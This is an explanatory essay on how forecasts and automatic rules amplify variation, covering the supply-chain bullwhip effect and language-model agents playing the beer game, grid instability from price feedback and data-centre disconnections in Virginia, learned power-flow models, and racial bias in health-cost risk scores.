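Most firms in a supply chain never see what the final customer buys, whereas Zillow could see what houses were selling for. A wholesaler sees a shop's orders, a distributor sees the wholesaler's and a factory sees the distributor's. Each uses the orders it receives to estimate what customers want. These orders usually vary more than sales do, and the variation grows with each step away from the customer. Economists call this the *bullwhip effect*, because a flick of the wrist becomes a wide swing at the end of a whip.

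Companies have long used software to forecast demand and calculate orders, often with fixed formulas and no machine learning. Researchers have recently used language models for the same task, and these models add variation of their own.

### Four causes

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analyse four causes of the bullwhip effect, all of which can arise even when everyone behaves rationally.

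When a shop sells more than usual, it raises its forecast, so it orders enough to replace what it sold and to build up stock for the higher sales it now expects. The wholesaler can't tell how much of the order is for each purpose.

Batching has a similar effect even when sales are steady. A shop that sells 10 units a week may order 40 every four weeks to save on deliveries, so its supplier sees orders of 40, 0, 0 and 0. Discounts also bunch orders, because buyers stock up while the price is low and then stop ordering.

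The fourth cause is rationing. Suppose four shops each need 50 units, but the supplier has only 100 and fills the same share of every order. If each shop orders 50, each receives 25. A shop that orders 100 while the others order 50 receives 40. If all four order 100, each receives 25 again, and the supplier has orders for 400 units when customers want 200. The shortage now looks larger, which gives every shop a reason to order even more. When supply recovers, the extra orders disappear.

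### How much forecasting adds

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how much variation the first cause adds. Suppose a firm forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last p weeks and waits L weeks for deliveries. It keeps enough stock, including goods on order, to cover L weeks of forecast demand. Each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any change in this target. When a new week enters the average, the oldest week drops out, so

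order = latest demand + (L/p) × (latest demand − demand p weeks earlier).

If demand in one week is unrelated to demand in any other, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

Chen and colleagues proved that the ratio is at least this large. It is larger if the firm also keeps a safety stock that it recalculates from its recent forecasting errors.

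With a one-week wait and a five-week average, the ratio is 1.48. A four-week wait raises it to 3.88. If three firms in a row each wait one week and forecast from the orders they receive, their bounds multiply:

1.48 × 1.48 × 1.48 ≈ 3.2.

If all three can see customer demand, the total wait of three weeks replaces L, and the ratio is

1 + 6/5 + 18/25 ≈ 2.9.

Sharing data has a limited benefit because the delays remain, but it helps more than the two bounds suggest. The 3.2 figure is only a lower bound. Following the orders through all three firms gives a ratio of about 3.75, because each firm's unusually large order tends to lead to an unusually small one five weeks later, and the next firm's forecast reacts to both.

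The formula has no place for human error. A computer that follows this rule perfectly will amplify variation every week.

### The beer game

People do worse than the rule. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) studied players of the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students about delays and feedback. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they have received and decide how much to order. They may not talk to each other, and only the shop sees customer demand. Orders and deliveries take several weeks to arrive. Each week, a case of beer in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs $1.

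Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, and nothing else changes. Sterman analysed 11 teams after discarding other games because of record-keeping errors. The discarded games tended to be slightly worse.

| | Peak weekly order | Variance of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 1.6 |
| Shop | 15 | 13 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 |
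| Factory | 32 | 72 |

The average team's costs were $2,028. Sterman compared this with a simple ordering rule:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order).

α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. With both set to 1, the rule cost only $204. Sterman found these settings by simulating the same game, so the comparison flatters the rule somewhat, but not by enough to explain a tenfold difference.

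When he fitted the rule to the players' decisions, he found that they had typically accounted for only about a third of their goods on order. He compares this to a restaurant customer who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because the first hasn't come yet. One factory player ignored goods on order completely and tried to close 65 per cent of the gap each week. With a gap of 30 cases and a three-week wait, such a player would order about 58 extra cases before any of them arrived.

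Afterwards, Sterman asked players to draw what customers had ordered. Most drew demand rising to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases and then falling sharply. They blamed customers for swings that the players themselves had caused, and many thought better forecasts would have helped.

The players didn't know in advance what customers would buy, so some overreaction was reasonable. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of demand was and removed the other ordinary causes of the bullwhip effect, but the effect persisted. It therefore has at least two sources, and a program that counts goods on order correctly removes only one.

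### Cisco's unsold stock

Sterman doubted that managers of real firms forget goods they have already ordered. He thought a more likely problem was that nobody can see all the orders that competing firms have placed. The best-known example is Cisco, a maker of computer networking equipment, which wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001.

During the internet boom, long before AI ordering agents, Cisco's products were in short supply. Customers who feared a long wait placed the same order with more than one supplier, intending to keep whichever delivery came first. Cisco treated these duplicates as demand and committed to buying parts to match.

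John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, blamed a collapse in demand too sudden for anyone to have forecast, and compared it to a hundred-year flood. Critics replied that Cisco's forecasts had assumed continued growth and had taken inflated orders at face value.

Both accounts can be true. Suppose customers want 100 units but order 150. If the amount they want drops to 70 and the duplicates disappear, orders fall by more than half, although real demand has fallen by only 30 per cent. To the company, this would look like an extraordinary collapse. Chambers's explanation resembles the drawings by Sterman's players, but customers in the beer game never cut their orders, whereas spending on networks did slump in 2001. The share of cancelled orders that were duplicates would be the best guide to how much of the loss Cisco could have avoided.

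### Language models in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replaced all four players with copies of one language model. They compared the results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech over 20 weeks. They also tried telling every agent what customers had ordered that week and limiting how much each agent could spend.

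| Average cost in dollars | No help | Customer demand shared | Spending limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

Long and colleagues report savings of up to 80 per cent against the students' average cost of $3,207. But a few teams with very high costs pulled up that average, even after the researchers excluded one with costs of $208,920. The median team spent $1,735, and seven of the 11 teams did better than GPT-5 mini's average without help. Qwen's result is more impressive, since only one team beat it. It is not certain which Qwen model achieved this, because the name is Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in the detailed results.

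The instructions also named the game, and its demand pattern has been in textbooks for decades. A model trained on text about the game could have roughly predicted customer demand from information the students were not supposed to have. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar demand pattern.

More information didn't always help. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69 per cent when it received five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much that demand varied. The more advanced models did worse with this than with the current week's demand alone. Data on stock and goods on order brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse, even though the main mistake Sterman's players made was neglecting goods on order. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) ran a version of Croson and Donohue's experiment in which sharing stock data made orders significantly steadier for three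 language models but had no clear effect for three others.

Small changes in the stated objective also affected costs. When Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise a weighted average of the costs of stock and unfilled orders, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent. By their own figures, GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22 per cent and Qwen's by 70 per cent, although they describe the effect on advanced models as negligible. The game had not changed, and a manager would probably have considered the two instructions equivalent.

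### The same game, thirty times

Long and colleagues also ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model, keeping customer demand and the instructions the same. The last column in the table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average cost.

| | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
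| Qwen | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Human teams differ even more from one another. In the 20-week game, the students' costs ranged from $696 to $8,785, leaving out the excluded team. But a firm can get to know its managers, whereas here the same model with the same instructions sometimes ran up costs more than twice its own average.

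The differences between runs grew along the chain and over time. They persisted even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip*, and a simplified model shows how it can arise. If an agent's stock target is one case too high this week and correct the next, the agent orders one case too many and then one too few. Random errors in the target with a variance of 1 therefore add 2 to the variance of its orders. The next agent treats those orders as information about demand and amplifies their variation.

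If each agent aims to hold two weeks of forecast demand and gives the latest week a weight of 0.2 in its forecast, the model's formula implies that each stage multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by at least about two. When all four agents make independent errors of this size, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 29, even if customer demand never changes. In practice the errors may not be independent. CyberCat Institute's 2023 post *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* warned that decisions by different firms may secretly be connected if they all rely on one AI system. Simulations of AI traders have shown that correlated errors can fail to average out.

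The researchers tried to reduce the variation between runs by asking the model for 10 and then 100 answers per order and using the most common one, but the runs varied as much as before. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy to begin with. This is plausible, but if the most common of 100 answers were always the same in the same situation, all 30 runs would have been identical. Presumably the top answers were sometimes so close that chance decided between them, and the small differences then grew.

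Training the model with reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, worked much better. At each step, the researchers simulated a group of games and made the model more likely to repeat decisions from the games with lower costs. One model learned from all four roles, and then a separate copy played each one. The model trained on randomly varying demand rather than the standard pattern used in the test, so it hadn't just memorised the answer.

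When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute this to each agent optimising its own costs instead of the chain's. However, the best version of the shared model had also learned from each role's own costs, and it differed more clearly in having experience of all four roles. Independent firms would find it hard to give a model that experience, because they would have to pool their data or agree to use the same model.

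These are simulations, so they don't show how often AI ordering agents fail in real firms. They also cover only a few models, none among the strongest available by late 2026. Still, *AIM-Bench* (2025), a separate set of tests, found human-like ordering biases in most of the language models it covered, so the problem isn't limited to one experiment.

### What steadier orders cost

Sharing data on customer demand is the most direct remedy, and it reduced costs for every model in Long and colleagues' experiment. Cisco would also have benefited from knowing how much equipment its customers were installing, not just ordering. But a shop that reveals its sales gives its supplier an advantage in negotiations, and may worry that rivals will see the figures. The benefit is also limited when deliveries are slow, as the ratio of 2.9 shows.

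A firm can act alone by smoothing its forecasts. Averaging demand over 20 weeks instead of five reduces the ratio for one firm from 1.48 to about 1.1, but the firm then responds more slowly to a lasting change in demand. If customers double their purchases from four cases a week to eight, the five-week average reaches eight after five weeks, when the 20-week average is still only five. The firm will run short of stock for much longer. Nobody can know in advance whether a rise is temporary, so no averaging period is right every time.

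Buffer stock lets a firm meet a surge in demand without rushing to order more, but the firm pays to hold it even in weeks without a surge. At the beer game's prices, keeping 20 extra cases at each of the four stages for 36 weeks would cost $1,440. That is less than the average team lost through its mistakes, but seven times the total cost of Sterman's well-set rule. A fixed buffer of 20 cases adds nothing to the bullwhip effect, but a buffer of two weeks' forecast demand does, because it rises and falls with the forecast. In Chen and colleagues' example, it would raise the ratio from 1.48 to 2.9 at a single firm.

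Spending limits are cheaper to add, and they prevented the most extreme orders in Long and colleagues' experiment. But the researchers set the limit at twice total customer demand, which they knew because they had designed the game. A real firm would have to base its limit on a forecast. A limit based on last year's sales could block orders a shop needs when demand has really doubled.

Human approval is harder to assess because, as Sterman found, people often order badly themselves. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for it. In the study, 69 people managed stock of single products, with demand data from real sales. They either made the final decision on each order or gave the AI general guidance every four rounds. The score depends on profit, and higher is better.

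| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with occasional human guidance | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the language model and the formula | 0.534 |

People improved on the model's decisions when they approved every order, partly because they noticed missing deliveries that the model failed to detect. Occasional guidance brought no improvement. Having a person check every order isn't feasible for a shop with thousands of products.

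Most firms would therefore seek approval only for unusual orders, a policy Baek and colleagues did not test. This policy should catch a model that suddenly orders ten times too much. It would be less useful against a gradual build-up along the chain, where each order looks reasonable given the one before. It also would not have caught Cisco's duplicate orders, because an order that a customer has also placed with a rival looks like any other.

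## Automatic responses on the electricity grid

An electricity grid stores almost no energy to cover forecasting errors, so power stations must generate as much as customers use at every moment. If customers use more than the stations generate, the generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency drops below its target, 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers use less, the frequency rises. Large changes in frequency or voltage can damage equipment, so many machines disconnect automatically, which can make the imbalance worse.

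Most of these automatic responses follow fixed rules and use no machine learning. Machine learning is used mainly for forecasting and, more recently, to replace slow calculations of how power flows.

### From forecast to price

Grid operators plan a day ahead by forecasting demand, wind and sunshine for each hour and choosing which power stations should run. Small percentage errors matter on a large grid. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, recorded a preliminary peak of 159,021 megawatts (MW) on 15 July 2026. A 2 per cent forecast error at that level would be about 3,200 MW, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) lists the effects of wildfire smoke on demand and solar generation among PJM's challenges that week. A forecasting model trained on clear summers would overestimate solar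 power under smoke, an example of distribution shift.

An optimiser then calculates how much each station should produce to keep total cost as low as possible without breaking the grid's limits. Suppose a city needs 400 MW. A distant plant charges $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it can carry only 300 MW. A local plant charges $50 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest safe plan takes 300 MW from the distant plant and 100 MW from the local one, and costs $11,000 an hour. One more megawatt would have to come from the local plant, so the price in the city is $50 per megawatt-hour.

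The grid operator sets the price of electricity using a forecast of demand, and some customers' devices respond to that price automatically. A car charger or home battery can wait until power is cheap, which saves its owner money and can spare the grid an expensive peak. But these responses change the demand that the operator forecast, which makes the forecast a performative prediction, one that influences the outcome it predicts.

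### When demand responds more strongly than supply

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, analysed what happens when customers pay the wholesale price as it changes. They found that the grid becomes more volatile, and eventually unstable, as demand's responsiveness to price increases relative to supply's.

A simple version of the loop shows why. Suppose generators offer an extra 40 MW for every dollar the price rises, and customers' devices cut demand by 32 MW per dollar. Demand is briefly 100 MW above normal. The operator expects demand to stay there and raises the price by $2.50 to bring in another 100 MW. By then the original cause has passed, and the devices respond to the higher price by cutting demand to 80 MW below normal. The operator now expects demand to stay low and drops the price to $2 below normal, which raises demand to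 64 MW above normal.

The feedback gain is the devices' response divided by the generators' response, here 32 / 40 = 0.8. If the devices instead responded by 50 MW per dollar, the gain would be 1.25.

| Round | Deviation in MW when the gain is 0.8 | Deviation in MW when the gain is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | +100 | +100 |
| 1 | −80 | −125 |
| 2 | +64 | +156 |
| 3 | −51 | −195 |
| 4 | +41 | +244 |
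| 5 | −33 | −305 |

Each correction overshoots, so demand swings between too high and too low, whereas in the bank example the feedback pushed defaults in one direction. If the operator changes the price every five minutes, the deviation triples in 25 minutes. Each device is working as its owner intended, by using power when the price is low. This complicates energy policy, because home batteries and smart appliances are supposed to make demand more responsive.

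The instability depends on the operator assuming that demand will stay the same. An operator that knew exactly how devices would respond could choose a price that balanced the grid in one step, but this is hard to know because the response depends on what millions of households have plugged in. Customers could also state in advance how much they would buy at each price, as large buyers in wholesale markets do, which would let the market set price and demand together. As long as most households pay a fixed tariff, the gain for a whole grid is probably well below 1.

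Changing the price more slowly also helps. If the gain is 1.25 but the operator moves the price only halfway to its new target each time, the deviation of 100 MW becomes 62.5 MW in the other direction, then about 8 MW, then about 1 MW. But the price also responds more slowly to a real shortage, so the operator needs more reserve power to cover the gap.

### Random delays for car chargers

Devices can also cause trouble without a feedback loop, by all responding to the same price at the same moment. If 100,000 car chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, are set to start when a cheap tariff begins at midnight, demand jumps by 700 megawatts within seconds. The tariff works well for any one car, whose effect on the grid is negligible, but it triggers all the chargers at once.

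British law addresses this with random delays. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must normally wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. It must be capable of waiting up to 1,800 seconds, and it must be possible to change the maximum remotely. The government's reason was grid stability, according to *The future is smart*, a summary of the policy by the law firm CMS. The regulations also provide for preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks. The later peak ends at 10 p.m., so without random delays this provision could cause many cars to start charging at once then.

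The 100,000 chargers add 70 MW a minute if their delays are spread evenly over ten minutes, and about 23 MW a minute if the delays are spread over half an hour. Power stations can follow a gradual rise like this much more easily than a sudden jump. But the delay doesn't reduce the total, which still reaches 700 MW once the delays end. The delay also wouldn't do much about the price loop. If prices change every half hour, all the chargers have responded before the next price appears, so the gain doesn't change.

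The cost to drivers is small. The average wait is five minutes, in which a 7-kilowatt charger would have delivered about 0.6 kilowatt-hours. If power costs 20 pence more per kilowatt-hour outside the cheap period, a driver who needs every minute of that period pays about 12 pence more a night. Most other drivers' cars are full five minutes later, at no extra cost.

Some chargers provide demand-response services, which let a company pause or restart them to help the grid. These chargers are exempt from the ten-minute delay, according to *Smart charge point regulations explained*, a page by the charger manufacturer myenergi. The exemption makes sense because the grid sometimes needs help quickly, but it also means a mistaken instruction could take effect on all of a company's chargers at once.

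### Data centres in Northern Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, where many data centres stand close together. Over the next 82 seconds, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of their demand. The data centres' own controls, rather than utility equipment, had disconnected them by switching to backup power, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid.

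Two fixed rules combined to cause most of the loss, and neither used machine learning. Under the first, automatic equipment disconnects a power line when it develops a fault, then tries to reconnect it, because many faults are brief, such as a branch touching a wire. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the line made the voltage nearby drop to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. There were six such dips, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds.

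The second rule governed when the data centres switched to backup power. Their batteries take over during a voltage dip, and in the most common designs the site returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many sites also counted the dips, and after a set number, typically three within a minute, they switched to backup power until a person reconnected them. Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance and Industry Efforts*. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and by then the voltage had been low for a total of about a sixth of a second. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

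The counting rule amounts to a forecast that a supply with three recent dips is about to fail. It treats the dips as separate warnings, but in this case a single broken part caused them all. No more than four dips fell within any one minute, so a site set to disconnect at the fifth would have stayed on the grid, unless its equipment disconnected for another reason. Some sites had backup systems driven by a flywheel and a diesel engine, which take over at the first dip and usually need someone to switch them back.

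Unlike the price loop, this loss did not feed on itself, because voltage rises when customers disconnect, and equipment that watches for dips doesn't react to a rise. The danger came from many sites making the same choice at once. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, blames this on the industry's habit of copying designs from site to site. He says the settings are so cautious because moving to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while a computer failure can be very expensive.

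The grid coped in 2024. Its frequency rose only to 60.047 cycles a second, and operators brought the voltage down from 7 per cent above normal by switching off equipment that had been supporting it. But the operators had not expected the loss, and although planners had long prepared for a large power station to disconnect suddenly, they had not prepared for so many customers to do so.

It happened again on a larger scale two years later, at 7.56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a fault on another 230-kilovolt line in the same utility's area sent about 3,800 MW of demand to backup power (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). This was PJM's largest event of the kind. Total demand on its grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW in two waves of disconnections (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). PJM said that reliability had not suffered significantly,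 although voltage and frequency had swung widely.

### What NERC and grid operators required

In September 2025 NERC issued an alert that recommended ways to study and connect large customers. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and similar loads. In May 2026 NERC issued its strongest type of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which set out seven "Essential Actions". It told grid companies to collect data centres' protection settings, simulate the loss of many sites at once, install fault recorders and test new sites before they opened. Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but the actions themselves were not mandatory and there was no penalty for failing to take them.

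Checking a site's settings is likely to reveal more than testing it. NERC suggested tests that change a site's voltage by at least 10 per cent in each direction, where possible, but in July 2024 the voltage fell by 60 to 75 per cent several times in a row. A site set to disconnect at the third deep dip could pass the 10 per cent test and still disconnect in an event like that.

Texas went further when its grid operator, ERCOT, required large customers to *ride through* brief disturbances, which means staying connected until the voltage recovers. According to Savalia, the requirements took effect on 1 August 2026. He also writes that when a site's settings are in doubt, ERCOT's planners are meant to assume that it disconnects whenever the voltage falls below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it doesn't reconnect. For the 2024 event, planners using this assumption would have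 predicted that every such site would disconnect at the first dip, but most stayed connected until the third. The assumption is too pessimistic, but it would have warned planners of the loss, and it gives owners a reason to disclose their real settings.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the second Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. The October draft covered sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC's spring draft criteria for registering such sites had started at 20 MW. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November.

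A threshold based on the size of each site does not fully cover this risk. Thirty sites of 50 MW and 75 sites of 20 MW both add up to 1,500 MW. If the smaller sites all use the same counting rule, the grid loses just as much demand, but the October draft would not have covered any of them. The higher threshold does make the standards easier to enforce, and the largest new data centres are far above it.

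Adapting the sites will also take time. Savalia says some can change a setting, while others need new software from a supplier or a redesign lasting years. He would like utilities to publish how their lines reconnect after faults, because data centre operators can't coordinate with a sequence they don't know.

### Learned substitutes for power-flow calculations

Planning for such events takes a great deal of computing. To study a grid with 1,000 lines, a planner might simulate the loss of each line in turn and check whether the others could carry the load, which takes 1,000 calculations. Checking every possible pair takes 499,500, and planners may want to repeat all of them for different weather and demand.

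Each of these is a *power-flow calculation*, which works out the voltage at every point and the flow on every line from what generators produce and customers use. The equations are not linear, so a computer usually solves them by making a guess and improving it repeatedly. Finding the cheapest safe plan as well, known as *optimal power flow*, is harder. A neural network trained on thousands of solved examples can calculate an answer directly from the inputs. It is fast because it needs only a fixed series of multiplications and simple operations. Solving the examples and training the network are slow, but they happen beforehand.

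The network learns to make its average error small, but an answer with a small error can still break a physical limit. In the city example, the correct plan was 300 MW from the distant plant and 100 MW from the local one. If the network answers 304 and 95, the line is overloaded by 4 MW and the city is 1 MW short. The plan also appears to cost $10,830 an hour, $170 less than the best safe plan, so ranking networks by the cost of their plans would favour some that break the limits. Such errors are especially likely because the cheapest plan usually pushes some line or generator to its limit, and even a small error may then exceed it.

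One repair is *projection*, which replaces an unsafe answer with the nearest safe one. Here the two outputs must add up to 400, and the first can't exceed 300. The nearest pair that meets both conditions is 300 and 100, which is also the cheapest. But the nearest safe plan isn't always the cheapest. If the network had answered 290 and 108, projection would have given 291 and 109, which costs $11,270, or about 2.5 per cent more than necessary.

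On a real grid, finding the nearest safe plan can be a hard optimisation problem, and solving it may use up much of the time the network saved. A faster method uses the network to predict only some of the quantities and calculates the others from the physical equations. This makes supply and demand match, but a separate step still has to correct any overloaded lines.

*Formal checking* tries to prove, before anyone uses the network, that it will stay within a limit for every input in a given range. Take a tiny network that decides how much power to send down the line when the city's demand is d:

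flow = 0.8 × d − 0.6 × max(0, d − 350).

The line's limit is 300 MW, and demand can lie anywhere between 300 and 450 MW. Testing a few values can't rule out a violation between them. A quick but crude proof combines the largest possible value of the first term, 360, with the smallest possible value of the second, 0. This shows only that the flow never exceeds 360 MW, which is above the limit, because it combines two extremes that can't occur together. A better proof splits the range at 350 MW. As demand rises to that point, the flow rises to 280 MW. Above it, each extra megawatt of demand adds only 0.2 MW, so the flow reaches exactly 300 MW when demand is 450 MW and stays within the limit over the whole range.

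The number of cases to check grows quickly with the number of switches. This network has one such switch, but a network with 50 could have more than a million billion combinations of switch positions, so practical checkers have to rule out large groups of them at once. The proof also applies only to the range of demand it covers. If demand reaches 460 MW on an unusually hot day, the same network sends 302 MW and overloads the line.

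Planners can reduce the risk by using a learned model only to choose which cases to calculate in full. If it flags 1,000 of the 499,500 pairs of lines, they can check those exactly. They would still miss any dangerous pair the model had wrongly judged safe. Neither projection nor formal checking can help with something the model of the grid leaves out. In Virginia in 2024, a perfect calculation of voltages and flows would not have predicted the loss unless someone had included the counting rule.

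### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The official cause was a chain of generator disconnections in Spain, driven by excessive voltage. Damian Cortinas, president of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, told Euronews (2026) that there was "no single cause". ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including poor voltage control, oscillations (repeated swings in power and voltage) and sudden drops in generators' output.

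Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without delivering any energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant producing 100 MW might absorb 20 units, for example, and only 10 units when its output fell to 50 MW. The rule, which was again fixed and involved no machine learning, in effect used a plant's output as a proxy for what the grid needed and did not depend on the voltage. When output fell quickly, the plants absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose quickly.

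The other means of control also fell short, according to the briefing slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules expected. Spain also had *shunt reactors*, which absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. At 12.32 p.m. only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some during earlier oscillations, when the voltage was low, and the steps they took to calm those oscillations then raised the voltage.

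At 12:32:57, plants near Granada producing 355 MW disconnected. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed within a second by 928 MW across five provinces. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more plants. The feedback gain was above 1. Many plants also had protection settings that did not follow the rules or suit the grid's needs. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, too quickly for anyone to have switched on the remaining reactors by hand.

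The automatic safeguard was designed around the wrong theory of how a blackout happens. It disconnected customers, which helps when there is too little generation. But the problem here was high voltage, and lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages, so cutting demand could not fix it and may have made it worse.

The panel's published list of causes doesn't include artificial intelligence, a bad forecast or a faulty optimiser. The closest link is through market prices and schedules. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes the ENTSO-E report's warning that solar plants may cut output rapidly when prices turn negative, which strains the grid. The report gives this as an example of a general risk, not as an account of what happened that day. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) notes that changes in market schedules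 on the hour have contributed to oscillations in the past. The final collapse began after 12:30, so a schedule change at noon could at most have contributed indirectly, by setting off oscillations that operators then had to calm.

The effect of small solar installations is also uncertain. Manufacturers' data show that many household inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, switched off because of high voltage. That would have increased demand on the main grid and changed the power flows on its lines. The panel could not investigate this in depth, partly because grid operators can't observe most of these systems directly.

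A least-cost schedule accounts for voltage control only if someone puts a price on that control or sets it as a limit. In Spain, conventional power stations faced no economic consequence if they failed to absorb the reactive power the rules required.

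## Health costs used as a measure of health needs

Health costs were a poor measure of health needs when US hospitals used them to decide which patients needed extra care, because untreated illnesses add little to a patient's costs.

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to help choose patients. To produce the scores, a developer fits a model to past insurance claims and uses it to forecast how much each patient will cost in the coming year. The industry estimates that it applies risk scores like these to about 200 million people in the United States each year (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*).

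### Why spending looked reasonable

A hospital would ideally rank patients by how much the programme would help them, but nobody can observe that in advance. Hospitals therefore assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and developers used spending as a proxy for need.

Using costs to measure health needs was defensible because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record every bill, and hospitals wanted the programmes to save money. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

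But spending depends on the care people receive as well as how ill they are. Even patients with insurance may lack transport, be unable to take time off work or distrust doctors. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $4,000 of spending a year for someone with good access to care and $2,000 for someone with poor access.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Access to care | Spending | Rank by spending | Rank by illness |
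|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Good | $20,000 | 1 | Joint 1 |
| B | 5 | Poor | $10,000 | 3 | Joint 1 |
| C | 3 | Good | $12,000 | 2 | 3 |

Patients A and B are equally ill, but B's care costs half as much. If the programme has two places, ranking patients by spending gives the places to A and C, although B is sicker than C. A better forecast wouldn't help B, because the spending figures in the table are already exact.

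### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes of a commercial algorithm in use, which outside researchers rarely get. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used the previous year's claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race.

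The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses probably did not fully explain the gap.

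One common test for bias is whether a score is equally well calibrated for both groups. Among people with the same score, it requires that

average outcome for Black patients = average outcome for white patients.

The score nearly passed this test when the outcome was spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that tested only how accurately the score predicted spending would have approved it, even after checking each group separately. The score failed only when the researchers measured illness instead of spending.

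The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Hospitals and insurers spent less on surgery and specialists for them, but more on emergency visits and dialysis. The study can't show how much of this difference came from poverty, distrust or the way doctors treated them. It cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, in which patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

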